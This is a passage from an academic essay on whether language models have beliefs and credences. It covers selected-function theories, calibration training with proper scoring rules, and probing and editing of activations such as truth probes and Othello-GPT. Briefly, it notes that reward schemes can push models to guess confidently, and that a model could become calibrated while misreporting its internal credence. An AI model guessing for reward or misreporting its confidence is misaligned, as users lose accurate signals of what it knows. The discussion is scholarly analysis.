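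Raters can reward a response for being true. Training then selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, so truth becomes part of the standard for those states, and they can be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that developers could also get this result by connecting a model to a camera or by pretraining it on text chosen for its truth. Text that was true by accident wouldn't be enough.

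This last suggestion has an odd consequence. If two developers trained identical models on the same text, one having chosen it for its truth and the other for its grammar, only the first model would have beliefs, even though both had the same training. The function that makes the difference seems to be assigned, like a fuel gauge's, rather than selected.

If truth is the standard for a model's beliefs, its credences should also fit together. A person who is 70% confident in a claim and 60% confident in its negation would lose money betting at those odds, but the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument against such credences that doesn't involve money. It adds up the squared distance of each credence from the truth, as in the Brier score. Her total is 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. With credences of 55% and 45%, it would be 0.405 or 0.605, so she would be closer to the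 truth either way. Hofweber and colleagues apply this argument to models trained for truthfulness, but not to base models, because the text that a base model has to match contradicts itself. In practice, the two standards are hard to separate, because a post-trained model that gives inconsistent answers may be failing by the standard of truth or succeeding at matching its original text.

### Reading a credence off "yes" and "no"

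To measure how strongly a model believes something, Hofweber and colleagues propose what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Give the model the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, A(p), and every way of disagreeing, D(p). Then

credence in p = A(p) / [A(p) + D(p)].

This is the division that gave 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80 for the question about Canberra. Keeling and Street rejected it partly because it ignores answers such as "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave such answers out on purpose. Someone who says "I'm certain" ought to have a high credence, but if saying so helped determine her credence, we could no longer ask whether her credence matched what she said. They don't require the credences in a claim and its negation to add to 1, since an irrational believer still has credences. They accept that the rule would fail for a model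 that could lie.

The formula gives a number for any model, even a base model, where the number reflects how writers answer questions. So the formula can measure belief only if something else shows that the model has beliefs. Training on feedback is supposed to provide the standard of truth, but it can also distort the measurement. If "yes" is right in 60% of the cases that a model can't tell apart, rewarding right answers pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1. The formula then gives a credence near 1, although the evidence supports only 0.6.

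Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report a related distortion in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a model by rewarding right answers, then averaged its token probabilities over each answer. These averages differed from the model's accuracy by a mean of 0.36. The model had usually settled on an answer in its written reasoning, so the answer's tokens were highly probable by the time it wrote them.

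### Functions that reach beyond text

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make a similar argument about representation, without claiming that models have beliefs. They distinguish a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next token, from the *ultimate* functions it performs by doing so, such as describing something accurately. They see little difficulty in explaining how a model's states carry information about the world, since text connects the model to the world through the people who wrote it. They find it harder to show that those states have the function of carrying this information.

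Their main example is a model trained by direct preference optimisation, with judges who choose between responses only on truthfulness. Suppose one response in a pair names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other names Sydney. The judges prefer the first, and training makes it more probable. If an internal state that tracks the capital helps the model favour such responses, training selects it for that reason. The state then has the function of tracking the capital, and it misrepresents Australia if it marks Sydney instead. The model can make many mistakes and still have states with this function.

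Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if an untrained model's random starting weights happened to match those of a trained one, its states would have no functions, and so no content, because the model has no training history. Likewise, a base model that reached the same weights by luck would lack whatever functions only the second round of training can provide.

Grindrod finds it odd that training on feedback, a fairly marginal procedure, should determine whether a model's states are about the world, since base models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a model is has little bearing on whether its states are about the world, because quite simple organisms have states with content.

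That reply doesn't explain how later training gives a function to states already formed in pretraining. A trait can acquire a new function, as feathers did when birds began to fly. Post-training could likewise give an existing state a new function by keeping or strengthening it because it helps produce true responses. But if no post-training example concerned Australia, an internal state that tracks the country's capital may have survived only because nothing disturbed it. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where training emphasised accuracy. They also argue, much as Goldstein and Levinstein do, that pretraining can select for tracking the world in some domains, because this is an efficient way to predict text.

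### Truth, approval and the answer key

The judges in the example care only about truth, but real raters reward whatever they approve of. Suppose raters know the right answers to 90 questions and share a misconception about another 10. A state that tracks what raters believe will earn approval on all 100 questions, while one that tracks the truth will earn it on only 90. Defenders of the argument can say that raters approve of the 90 answers *because* they are true, so truth helps to explain why training kept the state. The state's content could then be proximal (approval) or distal (truth), the same choice that arose for the bacteria. Training favours approval wherever a model can distinguish the two.

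Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may connect a model only to what raters believe. They compare this with the old question of whether perception connects us to the world or only to how it appears. But someone who trusts a misleading appearance may walk into a glass door, whereas a model that repeats its raters' misconception is not penalized in training.

Approval also seems to differ from truth when it comes to confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models tend to favour responses that express high confidence. Training with such a reward model would encourage a language model to sound certain even if it was often wrong.

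Checking answers with a program avoids part of this problem. If the program does the multiplication itself, 17 × 24 = 408 earns the reward even if every rater thinks the answer is 418. Truth has the best chance of being the standard in cases like this. For trivia, though, the program needs an answer key written by people, which may contain mistakes. The comparison with the key can also go wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a trivia answer as right if it shared enough words with a reference answer, so "George H. W. Bush" would pass when the reference was "George W. Bush". So even with checked answers, the selected function may be to match the key.

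### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that grading rewards guessing when "I don't know" earns nothing. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected reward is tiny but still higher than that of "I don't know". Damani and colleagues make the same criticism of training on checked answers, which rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-supported answer.

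A student who ticks B at random in an exam is trying to give the right answer, but she doesn't believe that it's B. Similarly, rewarding a model for right answers could make truth the standard for what it writes without making its answers express beliefs.

One remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1, and suppose that a right answer earns 2(1 − t), a wrong one loses 2t and "I don't know" earns nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it pays on average when

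2p(1 − t) > 2(1 − p)t,

that is, when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a right answer earns 0.5 and a wrong one loses 1.5, so a model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

Different users may want different thresholds, so a model could instead state a confidence, q, and a program could give its answer to every user whose threshold is below q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit the formula

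reward = c − (q − c)².

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over thresholds in this way to obtain the reward, which is the ordinary reward for a right answer minus the Brier score penalty.

### Training a model to state its confidence

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the best expected score comes from stating the true probability. We saw this with the barometer's marks. Damani and colleagues trained models with the reward above. For an answer with a probability p of being right, its expected value is

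p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, so the reward for being right is essential. A logarithmic penalty has this problem even if right answers earn 1. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

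The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and finally a number. For comparison, they trained another copy by rewarding only right answers, and a separate classifier to predict when that copy was right. They tested both models and the classifier on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

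| Training, and source of the confidence | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Scoring rule, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

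Rewarding only right answers made the model's stated confidence less accurate on the other datasets than the base model's. The scoring rule improved it, though an error of 0.21 is still large. In models trained on mathematics instead, the scoring rule reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects.

The reward reduced error more than asking the model to analyze its uncertainty did. When the researchers asked the copy trained only for right answers to write such an analysis, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the error of the model trained with the scoring rule rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

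Some of this improvement could be relabelling. One test is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one. On HotpotQA, the confidence stated by the copy trained only for right answers did no better than chance, while the figure for the scoring-rule model's stated confidence was 69%. But the figure for the first copy's token probabilities was already 72%. They carried the information but had the wrong scale, like a badly marked barometer. On the other datasets, the figure was only 60% for the token probabilities and 68% for the scoring-rule model's stated confidence, so relabelling is a less likely explanation there.

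In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison with three models trained on mathematics. On other subjects, the scoring rule reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.48 to 0.22. It also reduced accuracy, slightly in the two Qwen models but more in a Llama model, which solved 52% of the mathematics problems after this training, compared with 59% after training for right answers alone. The formula implies that the best policy would not lose accuracy in this way, but training may not find that policy.

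In Lee and Lee's own method, the model also reports a second number, r, its confidence in its reasoning. The method subtracts a multiple of (q − r)² from the reward when the answer is right, and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. This reduced Qwen3-8B's error on other subjects further, to 0.17, but stating the true probability no longer maximises the expected reward. If both multiples are 1, the best value of q is p / [1 + p(1 − p)], so an answer that is right 70% of the time should get a confidence of about 58%. Since models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, rewarding understatement may have helped by offsetting that bias. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better.

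Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 only on how it states its confidence. The model answered a trivia question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. They held the answer fixed and rewarded the rating with a logarithmic scoring rule, so the model could not gain reward by giving absurd answers. They report much better calibration, including on medical and common-sense questions not used in training, and suggest that a general awareness of confidence has emerged.

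### A credence or a better gauge?

If training with a proper scoring rule keeps whatever makes the model's confidence number match its accuracy, the number has the selected function of matching that accuracy. It is then in error if answers marked 70% are right only 40% of the time, regardless of what users want from it. What 70% means for a single answer is less clear. Damani and colleagues note that once a model has given an answer, the answer's objective chance of being right is either 0 or 1, although a predictor with limited information may still be uncertain. The number is best understood as describing a group of answers that the model can't distinguish from this one.

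Keeling and Street object that a stated confidence can't directly reveal a credence, because a program draws the number at random from several the model might have given. Training can reduce this randomness. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score that is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to its true chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the token "70" should get a probability of 1. The token's probability (1) then differs from the stated confidence (70%), so at most one of them could be the model's credence in its answer.

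A scoring rule penalises the simplest form of the imitation that Stephanie Lin and her colleagues warned about in 2022, in which a model copies a calibrated person's confidence. Suppose the person is right about history 90% of the time and about chemistry 50% of the time, while the model is right 60% and 80% of the time. Copying her confidence would add 0.3² = 0.09 to the model's average penalty in each subject. To score well, the model has to give confidence levels that match its own accuracy.

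But the model could still be imitating an observer who is well informed about the *model*. The separate classifier was such an observer. On HotpotQA, it was nearly as well calibrated as the model trained with the scoring rule, but it did somewhat worse on other datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the gap, including that a model may judge its answers better when it can use the internal states that produced them, and that writing about uncertainty helps. Their results don't settle which is right.

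Rewarding accuracy is also different from rewarding sincerity. A forecaster who is 90% confident of rain and wants the best Brier score should say 90%, because she expects that number to score best. This is why people say that proper scoring rules reward honesty. But training uses the actual outcomes, so if a model had an internal credence of 90% in answers that were right 70% of the time, training would push the stated number towards 70%. The credence might change too, but if it didn't, the model could become perfectly calibrated by misreporting it.

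A credence should also affect what a system does. In these experiments, the model writes its confidence after its answer, so changing "80%" to "10%" at that point would not change the answer. But when Damani and colleagues had a model answer each question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence gave better results than a simple vote. If three answers are "Sydney" at 30% and two are "Canberra" at 80%, Canberra wins by 1.6 to 0.9. The number then helps determine the final answer, but only because the researchers connected it to the vote, as an engineer connects a thermostat to a furnace.

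## States inside a model: tests for information, use and error

When a model writes "80%" after its answer, the number comes too late to affect the answer. A credence should help determine what the model writes, so it makes sense to look for one among the model's internal states. What a model writes depends on its *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer. Researchers can record these exactly, change any of them and run the model again from the same starting point.

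Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that theories of representation commonly impose. The *information condition* requires a state to reliably carry information about some feature, and the *use condition* requires that information to guide what the system does. Following a 2023 proposal by the philosopher Harding, they turn each condition into an experiment.

### Reading a state and changing it

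One example is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. To test the information condition, a researcher records a model's activations at one layer as it processes many sentences, then trains a probe to tell from the activations alone whether each subject is singular or plural. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry the information, at least in the statistical sense.

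The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results:

s = w·h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The probe's answer is "plural" if s is positive and "singular" if s is negative. Real models have thousands of activations for each token, but suppose there are only two. If h = (3, 1), w = (1, −1) and b = 0, then s = 3 − 1 = 2, and the answer is "plural".

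A powerful enough probe could pass this test even if the activations merely recorded the words of the sentence, because the words carry enough information for the probe to learn to find the subject. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a scavenger hunt. If someone cleverer than you can follow the clues, you still might not be able to, but if a child can, you probably can too. Researchers therefore prefer small, linear probes. But when such a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form it can't read.

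To test the use condition, the researcher edits the activations. Replacing h with

h′ = h − (2s / |w|²) w,

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights, reverses the sign of the probe's score. In our example, h′ is (3, 1) − 2 × (1, −1) = (1, 3), and the score becomes −2. If the model was about to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", it should now favour "is". Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about number from a model's activations and found that this impaired its ability to match verbs to their subjects.

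Edits can mislead too. If the verb stays the same, another state may carry the same information and have the same effect. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time, when either would have been enough. If the verb does change, the edit may also have disturbed other features that the same activations carry. Harding proposes checking that probes for those features still give the same answers. In our example, a probe that added the two activations would get 4 both before and after the edit.

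### When a state is wrong

A state can pass the tests for information and use even if it can't be wrong. Suppose the branch in the abandoned cistern covers a hole in the wall whenever the water is high, which keeps bats out. We can read the water level from the branch, and if we lift the branch by hand, the bats stay out. But if the branch jams, it isn't mistaken about the water level, because it doesn't have the job of indicating that level.

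Millière and Buckner agree that the standard of correctness has to come from somewhere else, typically a history of selection. If training selected a state for tracking the subject's grammatical number, that state is wrong when its value is "plural" and the subject is singular. Given such a standard, they propose examining the model's mistakes as a further check.

Suppose a model favours "are" after "The key to the cabinets". The researcher checks whether the probe reads "plural". If it does, she edits the activations until the probe reads "singular", leaving other information unchanged. If the model then favours "is", she has some evidence that the state misrepresented the subject and that this caused the wrong verb. The table gives invented results for 1,000 sentences that, like this one, have a singular subject followed by a plural noun.

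| Probe reads | Model favours | Sentences | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular | "is" | 940 | The state is right, and the model uses it |
| plural | "are" | 45 | The state is wrong and causes the wrong verb |
| singular | "are" | 5 | The state is right, but something goes wrong later |
| plural | "is" | 10 | Another state makes up for the error, or the probe misreads the activations |

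Correcting the state should fix most of the 45 sentences in the second row but can't fix the 5 in the third row, where the state is already correct. Millière and Buckner call that kind of failure a malfunction of use.

The check still depends on what we take the state to be about. If its function were to register the number of the nearest noun, "plural" would be correct in those 45 sentences, and the mistake would be using this state to choose a verb. The same edit would fix the verb under either interpretation. The figures count against the nearest-noun interpretation, because the probe's reading matched the subject in 945 sentences and the nearest noun in only 55. But they also fit "the subject, or occasionally a nearby noun", and if that is the content, the state is never wrong. To exclude this disjunction, we have to claim that training kept the state because matching the subject lowered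 the loss, but probes and edits don't measure the model's history.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists didn't include the rules or describe the board.

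At its best, the model made legal moves 99.99% of the time. Every game begins with one of four moves, and the researchers also trained the model with all the games that start with a particular one of these moves left out. When they tested it on the full range of games, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time. Yetman points out that this would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised sequences.

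Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did this with an error rate of 1.7%, but linear probes failed. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also worked if the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move.

A little algebra suggests why. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The disc is black when m and t are equal. If the activations hold m and t separately, a linear probe for black discs needs a score,

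am + ct + b,

that is positive when m and t are equal and negative when they differ. Adding the scores for the two cases in which they are equal gives 2b, so b must be positive. Adding the scores for the two cases in which they differ also gives 2b, so b must be negative. No linear probe can meet both demands, even though the activations fully determine the colour.

When Nanda and colleagues edited these states in the model's activations, switching a disc from "yours" to "mine", the model favoured moves that fitted the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein add that this kind of edit works even for boards that no legal game could produce. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Yuan and Søgaard found strikingly similar states in larger language models. It also reports that when researchers trained probes on random mixtures of the moves instead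 of a model's activations, the probes still recovered a weak and jumbled picture of the board. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from the probing method.

Othello-GPT therefore does well on the tests for information and use, but it is less clear that its states are ever wrong. The probes' error rate of 1.7% is about one square per board (64 × 0.017 ≈ 1.1), yet almost all the model's moves were legal, so most of these errors can't have led to illegal moves. In those cases, either the probe misread the activations or the square made no difference to the next move. Switching a disc in the activations makes an accurate state inaccurate, but this tests whether the model uses the state. To test for misrepresentation, researchers would have to collect the rare illegal moves, check whether the state for a relevant square was wrong, and see whether correcting it led the model to make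 a legal move.

Later research raised doubts about whether the model has a single, consistent map of the board. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that it instead learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but usually give the right result together. One test for consistency uses different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The same continuations are legal after each sequence, so a model with a consistent map should treat the sequences alike. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Keyon Vafa and colleagues developed tests from a mathematical theorem about this idea, and found that models that do well on other tests vary in how coherent their internal models are. The model also doesn't always need a map. Late in a game, when almost every empty square is a legal move, it often computes its move before it computes the board.

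Othello-GPT's state for a single square can be a representation even though the model relies on local rules. A frog's visual system also relies on rough rules, and it can have representations under all the theories of selected function. The rules matter more for the claim that Othello-GPT has a model of the game that it can use to plan ahead. Millière and Buckner find no evidence of such a model.

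Like the experiment by Shai and colleagues, the Othello experiment provides little evidence about models that learn from ordinary text, because a list of moves can't misdescribe the game it records.

### Looking for truth

A state that marked statements as true or false would be a better candidate for a belief than one that marks a disc as "mine". In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method with a version of Meta's LLaMA and six sets of statements, and the probes' accuracy was between 72% and 97%.

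None of those statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes failed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) reports that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had also been trained on some other negated sentences.

A probe can do well on the original statements by detecting whether two names belong together. "Paris" and "France" do, so the probe gets "Paris is the capital of France" right and "Paris is not the capital of France" wrong. A statement of this kind is true if the names match and there is no "not", or if they don't match and there is one. If the activations hold the match and the negation separately, no linear probe can read truth from them, just as none could read the colour of an Othello disc from m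 and t. But a later layer might combine the two, so the failure of these probes doesn't show that the model never distinguishes true statements from false ones.

Burns and colleagues tried to avoid using labels by looking for a state that was consistent across a statement and its negation. This method was also fragile, because truth isn't the only property that is consistent in this way. Whether most Westerners believe a statement, for example, is roughly consistent too.

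These failures led Marks and Tegmark, also in 2023, to look for states that stay coherent when sentences contain "and", "or" and "not". They found that the pattern of activations separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Their probes worked better at later layers when sentences were more complex, possibly because a model has to evaluate "Paris is in France" and "Proust was French" before it can evaluate the two together.

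Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that no single test is enough. They propose four conditions for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state should mostly be right about plain facts that we expect the model to have learned. If it records credences, they should do well on a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.
- *Coherence*: it should treat rewordings alike, work for combinations of sentences, and roughly follow the rules of logic or probability. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
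- *Uniformity*: one method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- *Use*: the model should rely on it, in the way a believer relies on beliefs, to decide what to write.

The 2023 probes met the accuracy condition on the original statements but failed the coherence condition on negated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the city results weak evidence against uniformity. They admit that the uniformity condition is partly for our convenience, since a model might track truth piecemeal, in a way we can't easily read.

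The use condition is harder to test for truth than for grammar. An edit from plural to singular should make the model prefer "is". But the effect of acquiring more true beliefs depends on the model's goals, because an honest speaker and a liar both benefit from knowing the truth. In a simple version of the test, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, then edited the candidate state to see whether the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. A more demanding test would edit the state for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and check whether the model also gave a different answer about where the country's parliament meets. We would expect that change if the state were a belief, but not if it were only a label for one sentence.

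Herrmann and Levinstein, unlike Harding, don't include a separate condition that the state can misrepresent. They think it would be redundant, because any state that represents truth can give a statement the wrong value. This is right if we already know the state represents truth. But a state that tracked what most writers accept could also meet the four conditions fairly well, since writers are usually right about the plain facts in the tests. That state would not be wrong when it marked a popular misconception as true.

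### Names that a model recognises

Other states help determine whether a model answers a question at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such states in *Do I Know This Entity?* using *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers using this method don't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they do when training a probe. In another 2024 study, researchers at Anthropic used it to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held the feature at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations and even identified itself as the bridge.

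Ferrando and colleagues found features that mark whether a model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. They found these features using autoencoders trained on a base model, but changing the features also affected whether the chat version refused to answer. They suggest that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism. The features seem to work partly by disrupting later components that normally carry facts about the named thing to the end of the prompt, where the model needs them to answer. The researchers think this recognition plays a key part in whether a model invents an answer, and that it may be a form of self-knowledge.

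A state that marks a name as familiar might lead a model to invent answers. Suppose a scientist's name appears in thousands of reference lists, but the training text contains nothing else about her. If the state marks her name as familiar, the model may make up a town when asked where she was born, instead of declining to answer.

This might only be a cause of failure, like a flat tyre, which stops a car without misrepresenting anything. *Use and usability* (2026) identifies a state as misrepresenting if it causes behaviour that would have been appropriate if things had been different, as when someone reaches for a hallucinated object. A flat tyre doesn't make the car do anything that would be appropriate on a different road. The familiarity state does fit this description, because answering would have been appropriate if the model had learned where the scientist was born.

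Whether the state is wrong still depends on its content. The table compares two possible contents for cases when the state marks a name as familiar.

| The name | Content: "this name is common in the training text" | Content: "I can recall facts about this person" |
|---|---|---|
| A famous athlete | correct | correct |
| The scientist in the reference lists | correct | incorrect |
| An invented name that resembles a famous one | incorrect | incorrect |
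| A rare name with one fact that the model has learned | incorrect | correct |

The state's history may help us choose. In pretraining, recognising a name could lower the loss by helping the model predict how text about a well-known person continues. That would give the state a function even if no one ever asked the model a question. If post-training then rewarded the model for declining instead of inventing an answer, and kept or strengthened the state because it helped the model decline at the right times, the state would have gained a function much closer to indicating what the model can recall. The same activation for the scientist's name could then be correct in the base model and incorrect in the chat model.

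Millière and Buckner's check on errors is less informative here than it was for grammar. Changing "plural" to "singular" replaces a wrong verb with the right one, whereas changing "familiar" to "unfamiliar" only makes the model decline to answer, and a model that declines every question never gives a false answer. Suppose the state marks the name as familiar for 95 of 100 correct answers and 90 of 100 invented ones. Switching the state off might prevent all the invented answers, but the state would hardly distinguish them from the correct ones. To show that misrepresentation caused an invented answer, we would also need to show that the state is usually off when the model can't recall anything.

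A familiarity state that passed this test would be closer to a credence than the percentage a model writes after its answer, because the state affects whether the model answers. But it still would not be a degree of confidence in a particular proposition. Someone can be sure that she knows about Marie Curie but unsure when Curie was born. A model that had a state for Curie's name but none for separate claims about her could not record that difference.

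### Representing without being able to err

Yetman argues that representations explain part of what language models do. On his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He says these conditions are jointly sufficient but doesn't claim they are necessary.

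Yetman considers the alternative explanation that a model works like a look-up table, which lists inputs with their outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. Besides Othello-GPT, he cites an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who showed a model 60 examples of numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they had paired codes and names at random. They also rotated the whole set of codes, so that the pairings were unfamiliar but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model did about as well, at 36%, although a memorised list of colour codes would not have helped with the rotated ones.

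Yetman doesn't think behaviour alone can show which kind of process a model uses. He imagines a woman, Maha, who has to pick up her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she arrives, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or taken every right turn. So we need probes and edits to find out which kind a model uses.

Like Herrmann and Levinstein, Yetman leaves out Harding's requirement that a state be able to misrepresent. Harding wanted representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman replies that a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else works well for a driver who stays on the highways, and that someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost.

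These examples show that an error doesn't always cause failure, and that failure can have other causes. But they don't show that something can be a representation if it can't be wrong. We can say that the map is wrong about the side streets only because there is already a standard for what it should show. If Yetman's conditions are sufficient without such a standard, the branch that keeps bats out of the cistern comes close to meeting them. He would then have to exclude it by saying that the cistern isn't the right kind of system or that its behaviour isn't robust enough.

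Yetman also takes no position on whether models represent the world or only text. A sceptic can therefore accept every result from probes and edits, but argue that the states are useful to a model only because they help it produce text, so their functions concern only text. As Millière and Buckner point out, tracking the subject of a sentence is one such function.

Gurnee and Tegmark might provide better evidence for states about the world. They found that linear probes could predict the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 models. The same probes worked for cities and landmarks. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a mapping between internal states and facts about the world doesn't show that a model represents those facts, because models can have similarly arranged states without being sensitive to the same property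 of their input. A state that carries information about a city's latitude also carries information about which other cities writers mention alongside that city.

Editing the state doesn't settle whether it is about Canberra or about how people write about Canberra, either. If we moved Canberra north in a model's activations, the model might start to describe a warmer city. We would expect this in both cases, since we can observe only a change in the text.

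*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that the missing evidence lies in a model's history, since its states can acquire content once it interacts with its environment and learns from success and failure. Coelho Mollo and Millière made a similar point about training on feedback. Probes and edits can't supply this evidence. They would give the same results for two identical states, even if one had only ever helped predict text and training had kept the other because it led to accurate answers.
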